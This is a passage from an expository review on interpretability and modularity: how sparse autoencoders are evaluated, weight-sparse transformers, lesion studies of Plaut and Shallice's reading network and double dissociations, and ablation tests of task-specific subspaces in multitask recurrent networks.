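Even a good dictionary leaves part of the activations unexplained. Marks and colleagues (2025, summarised by Shi and colleagues) used latents to explain how a small model makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of this behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This is good evidence that latents are better units than neurons for describing the task. But the model's performance collapsed when Marks and colleagues removed the part of the activations that the SAEs had failed to reconstruct, so the latents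 are not enough without this part, which nobody has interpreted.

Reconstruction error measures variation in the activations, so the size of the remainder doesn't show how much it affects behaviour. Braun and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with 593 latents clustered around one highly variable direction. Ablating that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. When they trained an SAE to preserve the model's output instead, it had two latents in the cluster.

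### Dictionaries with random directions

SAEs may score well on common tests even when their directions have little to do with the model's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first examined this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* using artificial activations built from known features. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained dictionaries with the same number of latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, but the other three designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

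Nobody knows the true features of Gemma-2-2B's activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three versions that were only partly trained. The first kept every dictionary direction close to its random starting point. The second fixed the directions at random. The third kept the encoder's weights random, so chance largely determined which text activated each latent. The rest of each SAE was trained.

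The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were scored in several ways. Probing measures how well the single best latent predicts a property, such as the language of a text. Editing tests whether changing the latents for, say, "Paris" can make the model place the city in Japan while still stating that its people speak French. The editing score is the average of how often the intended change succeeds and how often other facts stay the same.

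| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

They also had one language model describe each latent and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 90 per cent of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88 per cent of the time for the SAE whose directions stayed near their random starting values.

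The probing scores are the most damaging result because completely random directions keep most of the trained directions' advantage over guessing, which would score 0.50. With 73,728 latents to choose from, the best latent for a property can score well partly by luck.

The editing scores are less damaging than they look. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because it would leave all the other facts alone. Random directions score 0.55, only about a quarter of the way from 0.5 to the trained score. Directions kept near their random start do match the trained ones, but the limit on their movement leaves considerable room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have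 a similarity of about 0.02. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.68, and even that limit allows a similarity of 0.31 with a feature.

So a high score on these tests does not show that a dictionary has found the model's features. Training an SAE can still improve results, since fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of the evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs.

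*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* makes a related criticism.

This paper reports that SAEs often get similar interpretability and reconstruction scores whether they are trained on transformers with random weights or on trained transformers. Some apparent features may therefore come from regularities in the text rather than from what the model learned.

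More demanding tests do distinguish trained transformers and SAEs from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned to predict chess moves, so they could look for known properties, the positions of the pieces. Using the best SAEs, they could reconstruct the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a transformer with random weights. Simple linear readouts trained on labelled positions scored 0.98, so the SAEs still missed some of the available information. Makelov and colleagues (2025) tested whether editing a few latents could reproduce the effect of replacing a name in a sentence. SAEs with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones.

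Some scores also rate correct dictionaries too low. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) recommends abandoning two measures from a widely used test suite. On artificial data, one of them ranked a dictionary with the true feature directions and exact values below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

### Training a model with few connections

Researchers can train a model in a way that favours separate parts, instead of looking for them afterwards. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most weights to be zero. A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

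Training starts with all the weights allowed to be nonzero. After each adjustment, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. It gradually reduces the number it keeps, until only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later adjustment makes it large enough.

Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of neurons and other components that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. At the same overall loss on code, the circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models. Removing only the circuit severely reduced performance on the task.

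These tests show that a small circuit is sufficient and necessary for a task in that model, but showing that two tasks have separate circuits would also require a double dissociation.

The circuit for quotation marks shows that some behaviours need little separation. One neuron becomes active on both kinds of opening quote. Another gives a positive signal for a double quote and a negative signal for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal from it. The model therefore uses the same neurons and attention head to close both kinds of string, and only the sign of the second neuron's signal differs.

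The components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. Only some components have the same meaning throughout the training data. In circuits for harder tasks, some neurons still do other jobs as well, though there is much less of this sharing than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful to the model, or that wider models might remove it.

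Gao and colleagues also used their understanding of a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. The model closes a list with one bracket or two depending on a signal for opening brackets, which it averages over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did get long nested lists wrong. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar method.

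Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of comparable ability. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not yet keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

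As a partial remedy, they trained sparse models together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. In one test, they changed the quote signal in the sparse model from double to single and used a bridge to apply the translated change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quote. This shows that the translated direction can steer the dense model, but it doesn't show that the dense model has the same small circuit.

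A dense model and a sparse model can predict code about equally well, yet the sparse one uses much smaller circuits for the same tasks. How separate behaviours are inside a network therefore depends on the constraints during training as well as on the behaviours. Similarly, whether small networks shared neurons among a hundred functions depended on the choice of loss.

### The meaning of a single weight

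If sparse training separates the parts of a model, even single weights might have a recognisable function. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this without choosing tasks in advance. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those tokens, such as "the token is a number between 200 and 299".

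To check the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. The first had to recover at least 75 per cent of the rise in loss caused by removing the weight, and the second at most 25 per cent. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, and restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, the two recover 80 and 10 per cent, so the rule meets both thresholds. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, since one that always applied would recover everything.

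| Model | Nonzero weights whose rules passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The two models that Drori trained on stories in 2026 have the same architecture, so they give the fairest comparison. Sparse training made the share of weights that passed about six times as large. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed. Most nonzero weights still failed, and a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

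Single weights in a dense model are rarely meaningful, but sums of many small contributions to the weights might be. Parameter decomposition splits the weights of a finished model into components that add up to the original, only a few of which matter on any one input. Braun and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2025, and Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 version by Bushnaq and colleagues. Each component in that version measures one direction in a layer's input and adds a corresponding amount of another direction to the output. A component is therefore an operation that the network performs, rather than a neuron or a pattern of activity. For example, translating "seven" and adding seven might start from the same direction in the activations but use it differently, which would make them one latent in a dictionary but two components in a decomposition of the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues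 applied their method to a language model with about 67 million parameters. The number of components in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 even when they allowed four times as many, so components seem less prone to splitting than latents. The decomposition is still incomplete, since a deliberate search found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the model's output.

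## Damage to a network that reads words

Brain damage can leave people able to read some kinds of word much better than others. A patient known as CAV could read "applause" and "evidence" but not "milk" or "tree". He read 55 per cent of abstract words correctly and 36 per cent of concrete ones. Another patient, PW, who had deep dyslexia, read 67 per cent of concrete words and 13 per cent of abstract ones. People with deep dyslexia make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and usually find concrete words easier. CAV was the only known exception, as Plaut and Shallice (1993) note in *Deep Dyslexia*.

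PW did better than CAV on concrete words, and CAV did better than PW on abstract words. The loss of a single shared resource cannot explain this double dissociation. Neuropsychologists have traditionally explained such cases by separate modules, components of the mind that work fairly independently. On this view, one module handles abstract words, another handles concrete words, and each patient has damage to a different one.

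According to Davies, this kind of inference assumes that the mind consists of modules, that damage can remove modules but not add new ones, and that all healthy people have the same modules. Without the last assumption, CAV and PW might have read in different ways before their injuries. But even if all three assumptions are true, damage can produce this pattern without a module for either kind of word, as Plaut and Shallice showed with an artificial network.

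### A network with a clean-up loop

The network was trained to turn the spellings of 40 short words into meanings, and those meanings into pronunciations. The words formed 20 pairs, each with a concrete and an abstract word that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact" or "flan" and "plan".

The letters activate 32 input units, which feed ten intermediate units, and these feed 98 meaning units. Each meaning unit stands for a feature such as "found in woods" or "has duration". A second network turns the pattern of meaning units into speech sounds.

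The meaning units also send signals to ten clean-up units, which send signals back. The network repeats this exchange several times for each word, and the meaning pattern gradually settles. Training turns the correct meanings into attractors, which are patterns that the activity moves towards when it starts nearby. If the letters of "tart" produce a slightly wrong pattern, the exchange can correct it.

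Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words an average of 18.2 features and abstract words only 4.7. They based this difference on a study by Jones (1985), who found that people can more easily make statements about words whose meanings are easier to picture, with a correlation of 0.88 between the two measures. Plaut and Shallice did not claim that their features capture the full meaning of any word.

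Some meaning units were nearly specialised by design, because 31 of the features served mainly to distinguish abstract words from each other. But the connections that Plaut and Shallice damaged were not specialised in this way. Signals for every word passed through the same ten intermediate units, and its meaning went to the same ten clean-up units.

### What each lesion did

The trained network could read all 40 words. Plaut and Shallice then removed some of the connections between two layers, chosen at random, and tested the network again. They repeated this 50 times for each set of connections and each amount of damage. Some of their results show how much the location of the damage mattered.

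| Damaged connections | Share removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 20% | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| Intermediate to meaning units | 10% | 54.8% | 26.6% |
| Meaning units back to intermediate units | 50% | 74.4% | 72.8% |
| Meaning to clean-up units | 20% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| Meaning to clean-up units | 70% | 28.4% | 42.7% |
| Clean-up to meaning units | 70% | 12.2% | 21.6% |

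Damage to the direct pathway, from letters to meaning, impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete words. The average gap in accuracy was 22.3 percentage points across lesions that left overall accuracy between 15 and 85 per cent. Moderate damage to the clean-up loop produced no significant difference between the two kinds of word, but severe damage impaired the reading of concrete words more.

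These results include a double dissociation like the one between the patients. The network read concrete words better, and abstract words worse, after losing 20 per cent of the connections from letter units to intermediate units than after losing 70 per cent of the connections from meaning units to clean-up units.

The network's mistakes followed the same pattern. After damage to the direct pathway, 15.6 per cent of errors were abstract words read as their concrete partners, such as "tact" read as "tart", and 3.9 per cent were the reverse. After damage to the clean-up loop, the figures were 0 and 23.8 per cent.

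Plaut and Shallice explain the results by the number of features each word has. Concrete words activate more meaning units, so they make more use of the clean-up loop, which can repair errors from a damaged direct pathway. Abstract words get less help from the loop and depend more on the direct pathway, so when severe damage disables most of the loop, the network can still read many abstract words but cannot read most concrete ones.

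The number of active features affects how close a clean-up unit's output is to 0 or 1. For example, suppose each active feature adds 0.2 to the unit's input, and the unit's output for an input x is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With 18 active features, the input is 3.6 and the output is 0.97. With five, the input is 1 and the output is 0.73, much closer to the 0.5 that the unit would produce with no input. In the trained network, the clean-up units did have outputs near 0 or 1 for concrete words and closer to 0.5 for abstract words.

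Another prediction failed when Plaut and Shallice found that the patterns for concrete words were better organised by meaning throughout. If abstract words depend more on the direct pathway, we might expect their patterns to be better organised before clean-up begins. The lesion results and the clean-up activity still support their explanation, but it may be incomplete.

The match with the patients is also imperfect. PW's advantage for concrete words was 54 percentage points, about twice the largest average gap in the network. The network matches CAV more closely. His reading was very poor at first, and he also did better with abstract words when matching spoken words to pictures. This suggests damage to the processing of meaning itself, as in the network with severe damage to its clean-up loop.

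### Do the two pathways count as modules?

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in 1995 that a network whose work is spread over enough units can produce only single dissociations. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* reviews and extends their argument. The argument concerns networks that learn both regular items, which follow a shared rule, and irregular items, which do not. For example, "tint" and "dint" share a regular vowel sound that "pint" lacks. Practice on one regular item helps with the others, so the network learns regular items more quickly and more securely than irregular ones.

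Suppose an output is correct if its unit receives an input above 2.2, and the unit receives 10 for a regular item and 4 for an irregular one. If damage reduces both inputs by the same share, the irregular item fails after a reduction of 45 per cent and the regular one after 78 per cent. Such damage therefore cannot make the regular item fail without also making the irregular one fail.

This argument does not work for small networks, where a single connection can have too much influence. If one connection contributes 12 to a total of 10 and the others together contribute −2, losing that connection makes the regular item fail, while an irregular item that does not depend on it can survive. Bullinaria found many such large contributions in a network with 30 hidden units but very few in one with 100. He concludes that avoiding these artefacts can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden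 units as the task requires.

The small size of Plaut and Shallice's network is probably not the main reason for the double dissociation. The network has only ten intermediate units and ten clean-up units, so individual lesions may have erratic effects. But the gaps are averages over 50 lesions, and a second network with a different architecture gave similar results.

Bullinaria argues that the result is consistent with his and Chater's conclusion because the two pathways contribute different amounts to reading each kind of word. He does not dismiss the result as an artefact. He thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the pathways modules, and he suggests that researchers might do better to avoid the word "module".

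The network has two parts with different functions, as an observer could infer from the double dissociation. One part carries information from letters to meanings, and the other corrects the meanings. The observer would be wrong, though, to infer that one part is for concrete words and the other for abstract words.

Bullinaria later found that even a network without two such pathways can produce a double dissociation. He trained a network with a single layer of 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items. The irregular items appeared much more often in training, which made up for their irregularity. When they appeared about 30 times as often, light damage mostly harmed regular items and heavier damage mostly harmed irregular ones. This switch happened at different levels of damage depending on whether he removed units or connections, so some combinations of damage produced a double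 dissociation.

This result qualifies the 1995 conclusion, which did not account for cases where frequency and regularity have opposing effects. The result depends on a careful balance between the two, but real languages may have that balance. Irregular words tend to disappear or become regular unless people use them often, so the irregular words that survive tend to be common.

The result also depends on damaging the network in two different ways. *On simulating neural damage in Connectionist Networks* (2020) argues that researchers should fully explore how they simulate damage before drawing conclusions from it. If a double dissociation appears only when one lesion removes units and the other removes connections, it is weak evidence about how the network divides tasks among its parts.

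### Selecting rare lesions

Two lesions of the same size in the same place can have different effects because they remove different connections. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), Plaut examined individual lesions of equal severity in the reading network. Damage to the direct pathway usually harmed the reading of abstract words more, and damage to the clean-up loop usually harmed the reading of concrete words more, but either occasionally had the opposite effect. Plaut warned against relying on single patients.

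Juola and Plunkett make a stronger claim in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. They found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and argue that these are just the two ends of a bell curve.

Suppose brain damage affects two tasks equally on average, but the gap between a patient's two scores varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Among 1,000 patients, we should expect about 23 to score at least 20 points higher on the first task, and another 23 to score at least 20 points higher on the second. If researchers publish only the most striking cases, the two groups will look like evidence for two modules. Researchers face the same risk when they search a language model for neurons whose removal harms only one task.

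Short tests add more variation. Suppose a patient has an even chance of reading any word, concrete or abstract. With 20 words of each kind, the patient will score at least 20 percentage points higher on the concrete words about 13 per cent of the time. With 200 words of each kind, this will happen less than once in 10,000 tests. Retesting can show that a score was lucky, but it can't show whether a patient has an unusual lesion.

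Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, re-examined Plaut's result in a simpler network with no intermediate or clean-up units. Its letter units connect directly to meaning units, which also connect to each other. The researchers trained ten of these networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words and made ten copies of each network. They then damaged all 100 copies by randomly removing between 10 and 80 per cent of either the letter-to-meaning connections or the connections between meaning units.

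| Damaged connections | Usual result | Opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to meaning | Abstract words worse | Some networks at every level of damage |
| Between meaning units | Concrete words worse | A few borderline cases at low levels of damage |

Damage to the connections from letters to meaning could therefore impair the reading of either concrete or abstract words more, though it usually impaired abstract words more. Malharin and colleagues count this as a double dissociation without modularity. They describe the one-sided effect of damage to the connections between meaning units as partial modularity, because these connections seem to have become especially important for concrete words.

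Plaut and Shallice's evidence for the double dissociation is weaker than their evidence for the average gaps. They count a network as showing a disproportionate deficit if its error is larger for one kind of word, however small the difference. Random damage makes the errors vary, so some networks may show the less common deficit by chance. A convincing double dissociation would need one network that is clearly worse on one kind of word and another that is clearly worse on the other kind.

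The measure of error could also exaggerate the harm to concrete words, which have more features. Malharin and colleagues measured the distance between the network's meaning pattern and the correct one, not whether the network produced the right word. If all the meaning units were silent, a word with 18 features would have an error of √18, or about 4.2, and a word with five would have an error of about 2.2. Plaut and Shallice avoided this problem by having their network pronounce the words.

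CAV might be one of these rare cases, since he was the only known patient of his kind. But after severe damage to its clean-up loop, the network read abstract words better than concrete ones on average, not just after a few unusual lesions. Patients like CAV could instead be rare because few people have this type of damage and can still read.

### Inference to the best explanation

Davies treats the step from a double dissociation to modules as an inference to the best explanation, and uses research on memory to illustrate how such evidence can favour one theory without ruling out its rivals. The patient HM had normal short-term memory but could not form new long-term memories. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Another patient, KF, could repeat only the first of two digits but formed long-term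 memories normally. The theory could not easily explain KF, so his case shifted support towards a theory with a separate route into long-term memory.

Davies also discusses an explanation in which two tasks use the same two modules but depend on them to different degrees. Plaut and Shallice's network fits this explanation if we call its pathways modules. There is therefore at least a third option besides separate modules for each task and no modules at all.

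Chater, who is more sceptical of the inference, imagines two athletes with blisters on different parts of the hand. One can no longer throw the javelin but can still put the shot, and the other has the opposite problem. Both sports use nearly the whole body, including the same hand, but they put pressure on different parts of that hand.

In another of his examples, the two tasks can depend equally on the shared parts. People normally use their right hand and their legs both to pick fruit and to write on a blackboard. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left hand but can't write well. Someone with injured legs can write while sitting down but can't reach the fruit. The double dissociation arises because each task has a different back-up strategy.

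Chater still accepts evidence from brain damage, since even a single dissociation can be informative if a whole class of theories cannot reproduce it. In practice, his position is close to Davies's, because both would compare the explanations available for each case. The reading network strengthens Chater's case for caution about the two kinds of word, because it reproduces both the differences in accuracy and many of the errors without a module for either kind.

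### Evidence that could decide a case

Testing every available patient, not only those with striking deficits, would show whether the two opposite patterns are the ends of a single bell curve. Two distinct groups would be harder to explain by chance. Long word lists and repeated tests would reduce the effect of lucky scores.

Researchers could also vary concreteness and the number of features separately. If Plaut and Shallice are right about the cause, the same damage should impair concrete and abstract words about equally when they have the same number of features. If concrete words were still less impaired, the number of features could not be the whole explanation. The words should also be equally common, because Bullinaria found that frequency can reverse a dissociation.

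The location of the damage helps to rule out chance. Teuber's original definition required the two patients to have lesions in different places, but Davies points out that the usual definition in cognitive neuropsychology no longer does. If damage in one place nearly always impairs the reading of abstract words and damage in another nearly always impairs the reading of concrete words, random variation is a poor explanation. But such a pattern would not distinguish dedicated modules from shared pathways, because location mattered in the reading network too.

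Complete removal is a better test of whether a part is dedicated to one task, though patients' lesions rarely remove exactly one part. If a module serves only abstract words, a person could lose all of it and still read concrete words normally. In the reading network, removing 70 per cent of the connections from letters to intermediate units left only 7.4 per cent of concrete words and 1.5 per cent of abstract words readable. Removing all of them would end reading, because the letters have no other route to the meaning units.

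## A recurrent network trained on many tasks

The reading network has two pathways because Plaut and Shallice built it that way. A better test of whether training itself produces separate parts is to train a network without built-in pathways on many tasks at once. In 2019, the neuroscientist Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained such networks on 20 tasks, most of them commonly used in animal experiments.

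The networks are recurrent, which means that the units send signals back to each other and to themselves. In one step of such a network, leaving out random noise, the activation vector h changes as follows:

hₜ₊₁ = 0.8hₜ + 0.2f(W_rec hₜ + W_in uₜ + b).

Here u is the input, W_rec and W_in are the recurrent and input weights, b is a constant vector and f is the activation function. In Saha and colleagues' version of the networks, each step represents 20 milliseconds, and every unit keeps 80 per cent of its old value and adds 20 per cent of a newly computed one. Without new signals, a unit's activity would fall to about a tenth in ten steps, so longer memories depend on the recurrent weights to renew it.

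The network has 256 recurrent units. One of its inputs tells it to wait, and two rings of input units each present a stimulus direction. Its output is another ring, which gives the direction of its response. These are some of the tasks:

| Task | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Go | In the direction of the stimulus |
| Anti | In the opposite direction |
| DM1 | Towards the stronger of two stimuli on the first ring |
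| DlyDM1 | As in DM1, but with a delay between the stimuli |
| CtxDM1 | As in DM1, but ignoring further stimuli on the second ring |

The network has an extra input for each task, called a rule input, that indicates which task to do. The rule input adds a constant to each unit's sum, as the context input does for the unit that switches between AND and OR.

### Measuring how specialised a unit is

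Yang and colleagues defined a unit's task variance as the variance of its activity across the different stimuli in a task. To compare tasks A and B, they calculated the fractional task variance of each unit i:

FTVᵢ(A, B) = (TVᵢ(A) − TVᵢ(B)) / (TVᵢ(A) + TVᵢ(B)).

The result is 1 if the unit's activity varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. For example, a unit with a variance of 0.09 in Anti and 0.01 in DM1 has a fractional task variance of 0.8. Saha and colleagues count a unit as specialised if the value is above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means its variance in one task is more than three times its variance in the other.

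Task variance can miss units that a task depends on. A unit with the same high value for every stimulus in a task has zero task variance, but silencing it could still ruin the task. Yang and colleagues therefore also silenced units. In one network they found about 15 clusters of units with similar task variances. One cluster was specialised for tasks with an opposite response, and two others for decisions about stimuli on the first and second rings.

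The units in that network used the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of the ReLU that is always positive and has no upper limit. According to *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, which uses the same architecture, softplus closely resembles a curve that neural circuit models often use to relate a neuron's input current to its firing rate. Another common choice, tanh, levels off at −1 and 1.

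To see when clusters appear, Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different activation functions, architectures, starting weights and penalties. More than 80 per cent of the networks with softplus or ReLU units had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of those with tanh units, or with a rectified tanh that turns negative values into zero, had only two, the lowest number the procedure allowed. All the networks were trained on the same tasks, so the tasks alone do not determine whether units specialise. Yang and colleagues did not establish the reason for the difference.

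### Computations shared between tasks

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo investigated what the clusters compute. They trained similar networks on 15 of the tasks and looked for fixed points, which are activation vectors where the network stays if its input doesn't change. Some fixed points attract nearby activity, as the word meanings do in the reading network, and others repel it. A dynamical motif is the pattern of movement around a set of fixed points that carries out one computation.

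In a task called MemoryPro, the network receives a direction as input, waits after the stimulus disappears, and then responds in that direction. During the wait, the fixed points form a ring, and the network stores the direction as a position on the ring. The ring lies along directions in activation space that the output weights do not read out, so the network does not respond too early. When the signal to wait ends, the ring rotates into directions that the output weights read out.

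MemoryAnti is the same task with the opposite response. In a network trained on both, the activity for the two tasks separates while the stimulus is present, but afterwards both tasks use the same ring. To check that the ring was the same, Driscoll and colleagues gradually changed the rule input from one task's value to the other's and located the fixed points at each stage. They counted a motif as shared if its fixed points moved smoothly. A sudden jump was weaker evidence that two motifs were different, because the fixed points might have moved smoothly along another path between the two rule inputs.

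The networks shared motifs even when they were nearly ten times as large and had no noise, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing. It did not explain the sharing in Newgas's networks either.

In the networks trained on 15 tasks, clusters of softplus units corresponded to computations rather than whole tasks. When Driscoll and colleagues silenced one cluster, performance got worse only on tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro, the fixed points hardly moved while the stimulus was present, but the ring of fixed points no longer rotated to where it could affect the output through the output weights. Silencing another cluster disrupted MemoryAnti and left the fixed points of MemoryPro almost unchanged. The boundaries between clusters depend on a somewhat arbitrary threshold, and in two of the six examples the researchers silenced two neighbouring clusters together.

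No cluster in this network is used only for MemoryAnti. The task combines a computation for opposite responses with others for remembering and responding, and other tasks use the same computations. An experimenter who compared MemoryAnti only with Go might find units that matter for MemoryAnti but not for Go, and wrongly conclude that no other task uses them.

Reuse also helps a network learn. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on the other 14 tasks, froze its weights, and then taught it MemoryAnti by training only the weights of a new rule input. A network first trained on only two tasks, one with an opposite response and one with a memory delay, learned MemoryAnti about as well. Networks that had not learned to give opposite responses learned it much more slowly or failed. The new rule input could only add a constant to each unit's sum, so the successes are good evidence that those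 networks already contained the computations they needed.

### Why positive units might specialise

Driscoll and colleagues suggest that computations that could interfere with each other end up in orthogonal subspaces. If activity cannot be negative and training penalises high activity, these subspaces tend to line up with units.

The two-unit layer shows why. Its directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles only because one of them has a negative entry. If all the entries are zero or positive, the dot product is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it can be zero only if no unit is active in both directions. Positive units could still carry the two signals on top of a constant baseline. With a baseline of 5 in each unit, the vector (5, −1) becomes (10, 4). But the penalty makes a baseline costly, so separate units are cheaper. Tanh units can be negative and need no baseline. (The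 argument is only approximate for softplus units, which never quite reach zero.)

The rectified tanh is a difficult case for this explanation because it is never negative but does level off. Driscoll and colleagues report specialised units for the non-negative functions they tested, including rectified tanh, but Yang and colleagues usually found only two clusters with it, as with ordinary tanh. Yang and colleagues counted clusters, whereas Driscoll and colleagues measured how many units had low variance in each part of a task. The two studies also used different penalties, and Yang and colleagues' tanh and rectified tanh networks learned all the tasks only when they were of a gated type, which controls how quickly each unit's activity changes. The two results may therefore be compatible, but requiring activity to be non-negative does not fully explain when clusters appear.

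Yang and colleagues' result for tanh networks concerned only clusters of units, but Saha and colleagues later described it more broadly, as a conclusion that these networks lack modular structure. Yang and colleagues had pointed out that mixing the activity of units in a clustered network would hide the clusters but preserve how the network combines computations.

Saha and colleagues also credit Driscoll and colleagues with the hypothesis that tanh networks have structure that does not correspond to individual units. Driscoll and colleagues presented this as a finding, based on similarities between task periods, which followed much the same pattern in tanh networks as in the others. But that evidence is correlational, and they describe lesions only in a softplus network. This left open whether removing a subspace from a tanh network would harm one task and spare another.

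### Three ways to look for separate parts

To find out, Saha and colleagues trained 256-unit networks on 11 of the tasks. They then looked for a matrix Q that turns each activation vector h into new coordinates,

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_res),

where the block z_A serves task A, z_B serves task B and z_res contains everything else. To ablate a block, they set its coordinates to zero at every time step.

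In the strictest test, Q can only reorder the units, so each block is a set of units. In the next test, Q can rotate the space, so the blocks can be subspaces spread over many units but must be at right angles to each other. The most flexible test allows any invertible map with a limited condition number, which is the ratio of the map's largest stretch in any direction to its smallest. Every reordering that these tests need can be written as a rotation, and every rotation is an invertible map.

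An invertible map can separate signals that a rotation cannot. Suppose a layer carries s along (1, 0) and t along (1, 1). If s is 2 and t is 3, the activation vector (h₁, h₂) is (5, 3), so h₁ − h₂ gives s and h₂ gives t.

| What the experimenter removes | New vector | Readout of s | Readout of t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (5, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| First unit | (0, 3) | −3 | 3 |
| Second unit | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 |
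| First coordinate of the invertible map | (3, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| Second coordinate of the invertible map | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |

Removing the first unit harms only s, but removing the second harms both signals. No other pair of directions at right angles separates them cleanly either. The invertible map uses h₁ − h₂ and h₂ as its coordinates, so removing one signal leaves the other intact. Its condition number is about 2.6, compared with 1 for a rotation. If the two signals lay along (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), which are almost parallel, the condition number would be about 200. Limiting the condition number therefore rules out maps that separate signals by greatly magnifying tiny differences.

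Training leaves the network's own weights fixed. It adjusts Q together with two linear readouts, f_A and f_B, to reduce the loss

L = L_task(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L_task(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λL_reg,

where y_A and y_B are the correct outputs. The last term enforces the limits on Q. For reorderings, which cannot change gradually, training adjusts a matrix whose rows and columns each add up to 1, and a separate step then finds the nearest reordering. For rotations, a formula guarantees that every adjustment produces another rotation. For invertible maps, a penalty limits the condition number.

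This loss requires each block to contain enough information for its own task, but it doesn't require the block to be useless for the other task. The training therefore doesn't directly produce a double dissociation. The procedure makes one slightly more likely, however, because Saha and colleagues kept the version of each map whose ablations most reduced accuracy on the intended tasks. They calculated the final scores on separate trials.

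### Scoring a double dissociation

The double dissociation index combines four drops in accuracy:

DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0).

S₁ and S₂ are the drops in performance on the tasks that the two ablations should harm, and C₁ and C₂ are the drops on the tasks they should leave unaffected. The score is high only if S₁ and S₂ are both large and C₁ and C₂ are both small.

Saha and colleagues also applied the index to ten tanh networks trained on a different problem. These networks received noisy motion and colour signals at the same time, and a context input determined which one they had to report. The average accuracies were as follows.

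| Ablated part | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the unintended ones are 0.036 and 0.026. The index for these averages is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, so a network reduced to guessing on each task in turn, with no other damage, would score only about 0.37. The separation is therefore fairly strong, but it appeared only with invertible maps. Reorderings and rotations scored close to zero at every subspace size tested. Removing everything outside the two subspaces harmed both judgements about equally, so the network also relied on activity shared by both.

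In the same networks, Saha and colleagues found a single direction that predicted the strength of the motion signal well, and another for colour. Removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The two directions resemble the unit that indicates French text without affecting the reply.

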